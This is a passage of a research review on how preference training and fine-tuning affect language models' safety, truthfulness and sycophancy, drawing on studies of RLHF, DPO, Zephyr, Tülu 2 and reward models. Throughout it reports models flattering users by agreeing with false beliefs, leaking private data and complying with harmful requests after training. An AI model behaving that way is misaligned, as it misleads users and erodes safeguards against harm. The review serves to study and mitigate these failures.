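| Ethics | Say whether each of 983 immoral actions was wrong | Errors fell by 31% | Imitation, then preference training |
| Stereotypes | Say whether it agreed with each of 1,152 stereotyped statements | Agreement rose by 150% | Imitation |
| Truthfulness | Choose the correct answer to 817 TruthfulQA questions | Accuracy fell by 25% | Imitation |
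| Privacy | Withhold personal details marked as private | Leaks rose by 12% | Preference training |
| Toxicity | Continue about 1,200 sentences likely to elicit toxic text | Almost no net change | A slight rise in imitation, then a fall in preference training |

On the ethics test, the average error rate fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and to 40.3% with DPO. Agreement with stereotypes rose from below 40% to above 80%.

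These results show that training on this data can make existing behaviour worse, which the refusal experiment could not detect. But the two largest losses, in truthfulness and resistance to stereotypes, occurred mainly while the models were imitating single responses. The clearest loss from preference training itself was in privacy. In that test, the model was given several people's phone numbers, told to keep them private, and then asked for one. Li and colleagues suggest that the comparisons made the models more willing to follow the latest request without teaching them why privacy matters.

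The toxicity result fits what the audit found. Li and colleagues ran a toxicity detector on their training data, and 5.7% of the preferred responses and 8.6% of the rejected ones scored high. Imitation exposes the model to the toxic examples among the preferred responses. Preference training then roughly cancelled out this effect by moving the model away from the rejected responses, which are usually worse.

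A tendency to say "yes" could skew both the ethics and stereotype tests. Every action in the ethics test was wrong, so "yes, this is wrong" was always the correct answer. In the stereotype test, "yes, I agree" always counted as bias. A model that became more inclined to say "yes" would therefore score better on ethics and worse on stereotypes, without any change in its moral judgement or prejudice. This is an inference from the design, and the study did not test it. It may not explain everything, since preference training brought further gains in ethics, while the rise in stereotypes came mostly from imitation. Adding innocent actions to the ethics test would show how much of the improvement was real.

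### Which comparisons were responsible

Li and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness comparisons in particular made the models agree with stereotypes, by teaching them to agree with users' claims. This is a conjecture, because they did not train separate models on the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of the data. The test is also only loosely related to sycophancy, because the prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement without saying that the user believed it.

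They tried to trace the changes back to the training data using influence functions, which estimate how a model's loss on a test would change if a particular training example counted for more. They averaged the estimates into a score between −1 and 1 for each behaviour and training stage. A positive score means the examples tended to push the model in the direction it actually changed.

The scores partly match the measured changes. For stereotypes, the imitation stage had the highest score in three of the four models. For privacy, PPO or DPO had the highest score in all four. The match is weaker for truthfulness, where imitation had the highest score in only two models. But the published scores combine all the comparisons, so they cannot show whether the helpfulness data caused the changes.

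The researchers also picked out individual examples that seemed likely to do damage. For stereotypes, they chose a conversation in which a user asks whether blonde people are really dumb and one of the two responses says that some stereotypes are well-founded. The question looks more like an attempt to provoke a harmful response than an ordinary request for help. The audit by Chehbouni and colleagues suggests another explanation for the rise in stereotypes. If the training data contained many such conversations, the models may have copied harmful opinions during imitation from responses that workers had labelled as the less harmful option.

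Li and colleagues may not have trained on harmlessness comparisons. They describe the data as covering both helpfulness and harmlessness, and one of their illustrations is a question about shoplifting. But they used only about 100,000 comparisons, from what they call the "static" subset, which leaves out Anthropic's online batch. The remaining batches contain about 140,000 comparisons, of which 96,000 concern helpfulness, so the reported size is much closer to that of the helpfulness data alone.

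Li and colleagues took the term "static" from the paper on trlX, the software they used for training. In that paper, *trlX*, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) say they trained on the helpful portion of the static subset. The software's documentation, trlX's *Examples*, weakly suggests otherwise, because it describes a reward model trained on the "Helpful & Harmless dataset" without specifying which part.

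If the training data was helpful-only, the study is direct evidence about helpfulness training, and poor responses in the harmlessness data cannot explain the results. If the training data included both helpfulness and harmlessness data, either part could be responsible. Training one model on each part and giving both models the stereotype test would show which part is responsible.

### Why truthfulness fell here but rose at Anthropic

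Anthropic's large assistants improved on multiple-choice TruthfulQA after RLHF, even though they were trained on labels from the same project as the released data. The labels alone therefore do not determine whether a model becomes more or less truthful.

The supervised stage is the most likely reason for the difference. Most of the drop that Li and colleagues measured came when their models learned to imitate the preferred responses. Anthropic's early models wrote those responses, which contained errors that workers had missed. Anthropic's assistants instead started from a model trained to imitate its own prompted behaviour. This explanation is an inference from two separate studies. A direct test would apply preference training to the small models without the imitation stage.

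Model size may also matter. Anthropic's gain grew with size, and its largest model had more than seven times as many parameters as any that Li and colleagues tested. Li and colleagues expected similar trends in larger models, because earlier research had found that larger models are not inherently more trustworthy. Anthropic's result is evidence against that expectation, at least for truthfulness. Comparing the four small models doesn't isolate the effect of size, because their training settings also varied. During imitation, the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, was 50 times lower for the two largest of the four than for the smallest.

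The scoring method could account for part of the fall in accuracy. Li and colleagues asked each model to repeat the correct option from a list of four or five. Before any training, Pythia 1.4B repeated one of the listed options 91.8% of the time, and Llama did so every time. Training that made the models worse at following this format would lower their accuracy even if they could recognize the truth as well as before. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the options instead of having it write an answer. If Anthropic scored its models that way, the two results are not directly comparable.

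One published response shows how much the format can matter. Asked whether more people are alive today or have died in the past, the model wrote the number of the correct option followed by the text of a false one. Whether the answer was right would depend on whether it was scored by the number or the text.

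## Zephyr, Tülu 2 and the importance of the starting model

Zephyr and Tülu 2 are open chat models from 2023. Developers trained both with DPO on UltraFeedback, the public preference dataset, but the effects on safety differed. Zephyr's developers warned that it was likely to write harmful text on request, while Tülu 2 scored about 92 out of 100 on safety both before and after preference training. The difference most likely comes from what each model had learned before this training.

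### How GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) created *UltraFeedback* to provide a large preference dataset without the cost of human labellers. They took 63,967 prompts from six public collections. About 20,000 came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share, and about 21,000 from FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks. Another 20,000 were mostly model-written instructions and questions, and the rest were questions that invite false answers, including those in TruthfulQA.

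For each prompt, the researchers collected answers from four models picked at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 scored the four answers together, rating each from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Truthfulness meant getting the facts right, and honesty meant expressing uncertainty where the model lacked knowledge. In a check on 400 pairs of answers, GPT-4 agreed with individual human annotators 59.7% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

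None of the four UltraFeedback scores covers harm, and Cui and colleagues write that they did not intentionally add safety-oriented conversations. They add that models trained on the data could still be toxic or unethical when prompted adversarially. The data is not limited to helpfulness, though, because two of the scores concern truth and honesty.

The extra scores can change which answer wins. Developers usually average the four scores and prefer the answer with the highest average. Suppose a refusal of a harmful request scores 1 for instruction following, 1 for helpfulness and 5 for each of the other two, an average of 3. A compliant answer full of invented facts might score 4, 4, 1 and 1, an average of 2.5, so the refusal wins, though it would have lost on helpfulness alone. But an accurate compliant answer could score 5 on everything and beat the refusal.

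### Zephyr's recipe

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) started from the base model Mistral 7B and first fine-tuned it on UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The resulting model often opened its answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The researchers therefore filtered the dialogues to focus on helpfulness and remove unwanted replies, which left about 200,000.

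They then ran three passes of DPO on UltraFeedback with τ set to 0.1. They used the answer with the highest average score as the preferred answer and picked the rejected answer at random from the other three. The final model scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, with ten times as many parameters, scored 6.86.

Tunstall and colleagues state that their work did not consider safety. Hugging Face, which developed Zephyr, adds in the model card that removing the datasets' "in-built alignment" raised the MT-Bench score and made the model more helpful, but warns that the model is likely to produce problematic text as a result. An OpenAI model wrote the dialogues, so this in-built alignment probably included refusals and disclaimers.

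The paper includes the model's answers to two prompts with harmful intent, from before and after DPO. The model did not refuse either prompt at either stage. When asked for a scam text message, it complied both times, but after DPO it added a disclaimer saying the message was for educational purposes. When asked to roast the user, it gave insults before DPO and constructive criticism afterwards.

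Two prompts are too few to estimate a rate of harmful compliance. (Zhang and colleagues later measured a harmlessness score of 60.99% for the recipe.) But the model already complied before DPO, so these samples suggest that training on UltraFeedback failed to teach the model to refuse, rather than making it stop refusing. Tunstall and colleagues thought that adding harmful requests to the DPO data would probably make the model safer.

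### Tülu 2 after the same kind of training

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, started from Tülu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 that had already had supervised fine-tuning. They used DPO to train a separate model on each of 14 preference datasets and gave all the models the same tests. They also trained models on parts of UltraFeedback. The table shows some of the scores, out of 100.

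| Preference data | Comparisons | Safety | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 2 13B base model) | 0 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| None (Tülu 2 after supervised fine-tuning) | 0 | 91.8 | 56.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 91.9 | 69.3 |
| UltraFeedback, FLAN prompts only | 20,939 | 91.3 | 62.4 |
| UltraFeedback, ShareGPT prompts only | 19,948 | 87.5 | 60.2 |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | 158,530 | 93.1 | 65.6 |
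| Chatbot Arena votes, 2023 | 20,465 | 67.3 | 58.5 |
| Chatbot Arena votes, 2024 | 34,269 | 58.1 | 56.7 |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the safety score by 59 points, and preference training on UltraFeedback then changed it by 0.1 points. Tülu 2 had therefore learned its safe behaviour before preference training began. The scores don't show whether it learned this behaviour from dedicated safety examples or from refusals in ordinary conversations. The base model did not guarantee the result, since among other chat models built on Llama 2 13B, Vicuna scored 92.4 and Nous Hermes scored 43.9.

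The result also held for a newer base model. Ivison and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the same supervised training and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. Its safety score fell from 92.8 to 91.7, and its truthfulness score rose from 59.2 to 71.4.

The safety score combines two tests. One uses a classifier to check for toxic text in the model's responses to prompts designed to elicit hatred of particular groups. The other is XSTest, scored with F1, which combines the share of unsafe questions that a model refuses with the share of its refusals that are correct. A model that refuses all 200 unsafe questions and 44 of the 250 safe ones has an F1 of 0.90, as does a model that refuses 164 unsafe questions and no safe ones. The safety score could therefore stay the same while a model shifted from over-refusal to harmful compliance, or the reverse.

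Zephyr and Tülu 2 also differ in base model and size, and their developers did not give them the same safety tests. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, came closer to a controlled comparison. They trained Zephyr's pre-DPO model and the 7-billion-parameter version of Tülu 2 on UltraFeedback with the same recipe, but measured only how well the models followed instructions. Testing the same models for refusals would show much more directly how far the starting model determines the outcome.

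Their results do show why developers might choose settings that could reduce refusals. The best τ for following instructions was 0.01 for Zephyr's starting model and 0.02 for Tülu 2, well below the 0.1 that Zephyr's developers had used. If the labels favour compliance with harmful requests, a developer who lowers τ to improve helpfulness may unknowingly make the model refuse fewer of them.

This could realistically go unnoticed, because researchers continue to use UltraFeedback without testing for refusals. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) used its prompts to train four instruction-tuned models. They acknowledge that the dataset leaves safety problems such as toxicity and privacy unsolved, but they compared methods on benchmarks that measure helpfulness.

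### Preference data that did reduce safety

Preference training can make a model less safe even when it starts out safe. Direct evidence comes from training Tülu 2 on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Tülu 2's safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with about 20,000 votes from 2023, and to 58.1 with about 34,000 votes from 2024.

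Ivison and colleagues suggest that Arena volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers. The prompts may also matter, because volunteers choose what to ask, and someone who asks for something harmful will probably vote for the model that provides it. Those votes are in effect helpfulness labels on harmful requests, and Anthropic's helpful comparisons probably contained few of these.

The training algorithm also made a difference. With PPO instead of DPO, training on the 2023 votes lowered the safety score only to 79.4. Across the five datasets on which Ivison and colleagues compared the algorithms, PPO models averaged 2.3 points higher on safety, but nearly all of that gap came from the Arena data. On UltraFeedback, PPO and DPO models scored practically the same.

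UltraFeedback's subsets provide better evidence about the effect of prompts, because GPT-4 scored all of them on the same four criteria. Training on the ShareGPT prompts alone lowered safety by 4.3 points, while training on a similar number of FLAN prompts lowered it by 0.5. The ShareGPT subset also produced the largest gain in instruction following of any single prompt source. ShareGPT contains real users' conversations, which probably include more requests where helpfulness conflicts with safety than FLAN's standard language tasks do. Training on the full dataset, which includes the ShareGPT prompts, left safety unchanged, so the other comparisons seem to have offset the loss.

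UltraFeedback's honesty labels probably account for only a small part of the 12.7-point gain in truthfulness. Training on Anthropic's data, which has no separate honesty scores, still raised truthfulness by 9 points. When Ivison and colleagues replaced the average of UltraFeedback's four scores with GPT-4's single overall grade for each answer, truthfulness still reached 67.6. GPT-4 may have considered accuracy when giving that grade, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from judging truthfulness in some form.

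Ivison and colleagues had removed the TruthfulQA prompts from the main dataset, so the gain did not come from training on the test questions. When they trained separately on those prompts alone, the truthfulness score fell slightly, to 55.7. But the score counts only answers that are both truthful and informative, so a model could improve its score by saying "I don't know" less often, without becoming more accurate on the questions it already answered.

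Ivison and colleagues used DPO on Anthropic's data without the imitation stage, and truthfulness rose. This also supports the view that imitation caused much of the fall in truthfulness that Li and colleagues found. However, the two studies used different models and scoring methods, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of imitation.

### Losing refusals through harmless fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning can also remove refusals, even when nothing in the data is harmful. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two safety-trained models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat, for one pass on public sets of ordinary instructions and answers. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibits. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that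 received a 5.

Training on the Alpaca dataset raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama 2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Training on a second dataset, Dolly, raised the rates from 4.5% to 23.9% and from 0.6% to 12.1%. (The starting rates differ because the researchers used a different system prompt with each dataset.) Both models still refused many harmful requests, but training on harmless data had clearly weakened their safety training. Fraud and malware were among the categories where safety consistently declined more in both models.

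Qi and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The models may forget their earlier training as the weights change, or learning to be more useful may conflict with learning to refuse. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two.

These results don't show that preference training is safer than supervised fine-tuning. Training on UltraFeedback left Tülu 2's safety score unchanged, but DPO penalizes moving away from the starting model, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning does not. The size of the updates also differed. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 with a learning rate 40 times higher than Ivison and colleagues used for DPO, and found that higher learning rates generally worsened the loss of safety. The Chatbot Arena results show that preference training can do serious damage too.

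One defence is to mix safety examples, which pair harmful instructions with refusals, into the new training data. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 31.8% after fine-tuning on Alpaca alone, and 21.8% when 250 safety examples were added. Adding more brought little further benefit, with rates of 19.7% for 500 examples and 22.1% for 1,000. All three rates were still at least three and a half times the rate before fine-tuning.

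### Teaching safety during pretraining

Another approach is to make the starting model harder to damage. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters from scratch and changed the data used in pretraining, the stage that produces a base model. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the context and the risks. For the most harmful material, they wrote dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and educational texts about why such requests are wrong. They also inserted a marker into harmful passages so that the model would learn to distinguish them from safe text.

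All the models then went through supervised fine-tuning on Zephyr's filtered UltraChat dialogues and a set of safety examples. Afterwards they all complied with few harmful requests, and the models with ordinary pretraining looked about as safe as the others. Differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models again, this time on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Pretraining data | Harmful compliance after mathematics training |
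|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 38.8% |
| Only the text rated safest | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education added | 20.0% |
| The same, with harm markers added | About 8% |

Training on mathematics nearly quadrupled the rate of harmful compliance in the model with ordinary pretraining. The models with the full set of safety data and markers kept most of their safety. Removing harmful text without replacing it gave a worse result than leaving it in. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the model never having learned how to respond to such material.

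When the researchers introduced the markers only during supervised fine-tuning, harmful compliance after the mathematics training was about 30%, nearly four times the rate with markers in pretraining. Models with equally low rates of harmful compliance before further training can therefore differ greatly in how much safety they lose.

Helpfulness comparisons could be a harder test than the supervised fine-tuning on mathematics used in this experiment. Training on mathematics problems doesn't reward compliance with harmful requests, but training on labels like the Chatbot Arena votes may do so directly. Safety pretraining might protect a model less well against such training.

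The evidence on over-refusal is mostly favourable. Maini and colleagues found that safety pretraining caused no loss of helpfulness on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics, although elsewhere in the paper they mention a modest downside from over-refusal. The method requires control over pretraining, so a developer who downloads a finished base model, as Zephyr's did, cannot use it.

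## Why preference data rewards agreement with the user

Preference training can make a model more sycophantic. If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, a reward model trained on their choices may learn to score agreement highly.

### Early evidence

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) tested helpful-only models trained with RLHF for sycophancy. In their prompts, users described their views, then asked a multiple-choice question about politics, philosophy or natural language processing research. The models tended to pick the answer that matched the user's view. Many of these questions were matters of opinion, though, and few real users begin by describing their beliefs.

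*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more realistic tasks. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

All five assistants had learned partly from human feedback, but that alone did not prove the feedback was responsible. The researchers examined 15,000 comparisons from the helpful part of Anthropic's dataset. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, friendlier or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model used these features to predict which response human workers had preferred. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter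 reward model.

With the other features equal, a response that matched the user's beliefs was more likely to win. Agreement was consistently one of the strongest predictors, but its effect was modest, since no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. More truthful responses were also more likely to win, so the labels rewarded both truth and agreement, which conflict only when the user is wrong.

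To test that conflict, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. To make the agreeing responses as persuasive as possible, they generated 4,096 for each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these above a bare correction, such as "That seems wrong to me", 95% of the time. This probably reflects low scores for unhelpfully short answers as well as high scores for agreement. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but for the hardest misconceptions agreement scored higher 45% of the time.

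Crowdworkers also usually preferred the correction that came with an explanation, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They were judging someone else's misconception and could not look anything up, so collecting more labels of this kind would not fully solve the problem.

### Optimization did not always increase sycophancy

Sharma and colleagues found that optimizing against reward models had mixed effects on sycophancy, which suggests that the reward models do not favour agreement everywhere. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection, which samples N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. They measured whether the model praised a text more when the user liked it (feedback), changed its answers to match the user's beliefs (answers), and repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem (mimicry).

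| Optimization | Feedback | Answers | Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of up to 32 answers from a helpful-only Claude 1.3, using Claude 2's reward model | Rose | Fell | Fell |
| Reinforcement learning for Claude 2 | Rose | No reported rise | Rose |
| Reinforcement learning for a 52-billion-parameter helpful-only model | Rose | Rose | No clear trend |

Claude 2's reward model was trained on both human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness, so the first two rows do not isolate the effect of helpfulness data. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed too. The third row concerns a model that Perez and colleagues had also studied.

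Optimization also reduced sycophancy on the misconceptions when the researchers began with a model they had told to be sycophantic. But even when they used Claude 2's reward model to select the best of 4,096 answers, the selected answer was still sycophantic for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions. A perfect judge of truth would have reduced this to about 25%.

### Much of the agreement is appropriate

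A preference for agreement is not always a fault, since many users are right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study at Meta, accounted for this by using a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each response agreed with it. The table shows how often the preferred response agreed more strongly than the other response, minus how often it agreed less strongly, in percentage points.

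| Users' claims | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Community Alignment is a dataset designed to capture diverse values, with annotators from five countries. Its annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable response when a moral claim was invalid, while Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured the more agreeable one. The bias towards agreement therefore depends on who chooses, what they are asked to judge and what the user has claimed, which weakens the explanation that people generally like flattery.

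Even appropriate agreement can teach a reward model the wrong lesson. If users make many valid claims in a dataset, the model may learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with invalid claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it by training models on the datasets.

### How optimization amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimizing a reward makes a model more sycophantic. They start from the exact solution to the RLHF objective, which weights each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\tau}$. (They write β for 1/τ, so in their paper a large β means strong optimization.)

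Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let $A$ be 1 for an answer that agrees with the belief and 0 for one that does not. Training changes the rate of agreement by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[A]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[A]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(A,\,e^{r/\tau}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r/\tau}\right]}$$

The denominator is always positive, so the sign of the covariance determines whether agreement rises or falls. The covariance is positive, and agreement rises, exactly when the starting model's agreeing answers have a higher average weight $e^{r/\tau}$ than its correcting ones.

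Let $p$ be the starting rate of agreement, $m_1$ the average weight of the agreeing answers and $m_0$ that of the correcting answers. The new rate is then

$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, every agreeing answer scores 1, every correction scores 0, and $\tau=1$. The weights are $e^1\approx 2.72$ and $e^0=1$, so the new rate of agreement is 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.70), or about 54%. With $\tau=0.5$ the rate would be 76%, and with $\tau=0.1$ the model would almost always agree.

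A model that rarely agrees with false beliefs at the start has some protection, but not under strong optimization. If it starts at a rate of 1%, the same one-point advantage raises agreement to only 2.7% at $\tau=1$, but to more than 99% at $\tau=0.1$.

Best-of-N selection works similarly, but weights answers by rank instead of exact score. If answers that agree with the user always outscore corrections, and a model agrees 30% of the time, the highest-scoring of four answers will agree 76% of the time.

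### The mean reward gap

When optimization is weak (large $\tau$), the sign of the mean reward gap, $\Delta$, predicts whether agreement rises or falls. This gap is the average score of the agreeing answers minus the average score of the correcting ones, and agreement changes by about $p(1-p)\Delta/\tau$. In the example with $\tau=10$, this gives a rise of 2.1 percentage points, which matches the exact result.

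Strong optimization can shift answers in the opposite direction from the gap in average scores, because the exponential weight favours the highest-scoring answers. Suppose that all agreeing answers score 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% score 5. Corrections then average only 0.25. Under weaker optimization ($\tau=5$), agreement rises from 30% to 33%, but under stronger optimization ($\tau=1$), it falls to 12% because the few high-scoring corrections dominate. A few very persuasive agreeing answers could instead increase agreement.

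The reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers comes only from comparisons that include one of each. Training uses only score differences, so comparing two agreeing answers or two corrections cannot show how high one group should score relative to the other.

In the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller's chance $P$ of preferring the first answer corresponds to a score difference of $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, known as the log-odds. If labellers prefer the agreeing answer 73% of the time in every mixed pair, the difference is 1 point, as in the example above. Where the chances vary, the mean reward gap is the average of the log-odds over all mixed pairs:

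$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{\text{mixed pairs}}\left[\log\frac{P(\text{agreeing}\succ\text{correcting})}{1-P(\text{agreeing}\succ\text{correcting})}\right]$$

Labellers can therefore prefer agreement in most comparisons even when agreeing answers score lower on average than corrections. For example, if 80% of the agreeing answers are tactful and beat corrections 65% of the time, while the other 20% are absurd and win 2% of the time, agreement wins 52% of its comparisons with corrections. But the tactful answers score 0.62 points above the corrections and the absurd ones 3.89 points below, so agreeing answers score 0.28 points lower on average.

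This result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that fits the labellers' preferences exactly. Shapira and colleagues show that when the fit is imperfect, the gap is certain to favour agreement only if the labellers' bias is large enough relative to the reward model's error.

They also suggest that labellers might have such a bias because a person may choose the more supportive answer or may share the user's misconception. Shared misconceptions should matter most when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers, as in Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. They predict that separate labellers would make models less sycophantic, but have not tested this.

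### The smallest penalty that prevents a rise

Shapira and colleagues then ask how to stop training from increasing sycophancy while changing as little else as possible. They consider all models that agree with a false belief no more often than the starting model does. From these, they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the model that ordinary RLHF would produce.

The solution is to subtract a fixed penalty, $\lambda$, from the score of every agreeing answer to a prompt with a false belief. This multiplies the average weight of the agreeing answers by $e^{-\lambda/\tau}$. Agreement returns to its starting rate when the two groups have equal average weights:

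$$m_1e^{-\lambda/\tau}=m_0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\lambda=\tau\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

The penalty is zero if $m_1$ is no greater than $m_0$, because agreement would not rise. In the example, $m_1=e$, $m_0=1$ and $\tau=1$, so the penalty is 1 point. Every answer then scores 0, and the model agrees 30% of the time, as before. When scores vary within each group, training still favours better agreeing answers over worse ones, and better corrections over worse ones. The penalty therefore preserves as much as possible of what the model learns from the reward.

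The penalty keeps sycophancy from rising but does not reduce what already exists, so the model still agrees with the false belief 30% of the time. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also take a lot of computation. Shapira and colleagues propose a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, but this controls only the average, so agreement could still rise on some of them.

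They did not train a model with their penalty. That would require a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement, which is difficult when a user only implies a belief or an answer is hedged. Training would also push the model towards whatever forms of agreement the detector missed.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tested a penalty of the same general form. They trained a small classifier to detect sycophancy from a reward model's internal activations, then subtracted the classifier's output from the reward. They used UltraRM, a reward model from the developers of UltraFeedback, to select the best of up to 32 comments on a poem. As the number of comments to choose from grew, the selected comment depended more on whether the user liked the poem under the ordinary reward, but less under the penalized reward. This supports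 the basic idea, but the researchers did not use the smallest possible penalty or measure its effect on other abilities.

### What public reward models favour

Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' tests. The user suggested an answer in some prompts and challenged the model's first answer in others. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. They then scored all 128 with public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

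Agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, with similar results for all three reward models. The researchers then applied best-of-N selection to answers from another model. Sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, so the original scores predicted the direction of change even for a different model's answers.

Optimizing these reward models should make a model more honest on the 60% to 70% of prompts where corrections scored higher, but it can make the model less honest on the others. Suppose that a model starts at 30% agreement on every prompt, and that agreement scores one point higher than correction on 35% of prompts and one point lower on the rest. With $\tau=1$, agreement rises to 54% on the first group and falls to 14% on the second, so the average drops to 28%. With $\tau=0.1$, the model almost always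 agrees on the first group and almost never on the second, and the average rises to 35%. Average agreement can therefore change little while agreement on individual prompts changes a lot in both directions, which may also help explain the mixed results from 2023.

The estimate of 30% to 40% is uncertain because the two instructions may have changed the style of the responses as well as their content. A reward model might give higher scores to an encouraging tone or a certain length, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for this. Some prompts also contained no false belief to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

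Other reward models vary much more. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often five of them switched from a right answer to a wrong one the user had suggested. The rates ranged from 11% or 12% for one model on one set of questions to 87% for another model on another set. Removing the direction that represented agreement from a reward model's activations cut one rate from 36.5% to 16.0% but raised another from 75.6% to 88.7%.

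### Other sources of agreement

Shapira and colleagues take the starting model's rate of agreement as given, so their theory does not explain why a model would agree 30% of the time before preference training. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) suggests that factual sycophancy is part of a more general tendency to use information in the prompt. Models also changed their answers to match other sources, especially ones described as reliable. When the user and another source gave different wrong answers, the models followed the other source more often, which a desire to please the user would not explain.

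The prompt can increase sycophancy even without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7 percentage points. Preference training can amplify such tendencies, which fits the overly agreeable ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, but it may not be the only cause.

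DPO can also pass on sycophancy through comparisons that look neutral. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a model becomes more sycophantic when a sycophantic model wrote the preferred answers, even if the answers seem unrelated to agreement. The effect is spread throughout the data, since training on a subset chosen to maximize sycophancy increased it little more than training on a random subset. Removing the comparisons that openly reward agreement may therefore not be enough to prevent sycophancy.

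### Attempts at mitigation in 2026

Using AI labellers instead of human ones can still reward agreement with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. One rule rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B with pairs of opposing rules, one emphasizing a value and the other suppressing it. Models trained with the emphasizing rules agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, against 36.9% for those trained with the suppressing rules. The researchers had chosen 20 values likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

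*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a similar failure with preferences that a language model produced by following Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Those principles discourage sycophancy, yet a reward model fitted to the preferences gave sycophancy a positive weight. One remedy is to build the reward from named behaviours and forbid positive weights on the undesirable ones, but this works only for behaviours the developer has thought to list.

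Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used no preference labels. Their model answers a true-or-false question 64 times and, with each answer, predicts what percentage of people would say "true". An answer gets a higher reward if it is more common among the 64 than the predictions implied. They prove that, under certain assumptions and with enough answers, simply following the user's view gets a lower reward on average than answering honestly.

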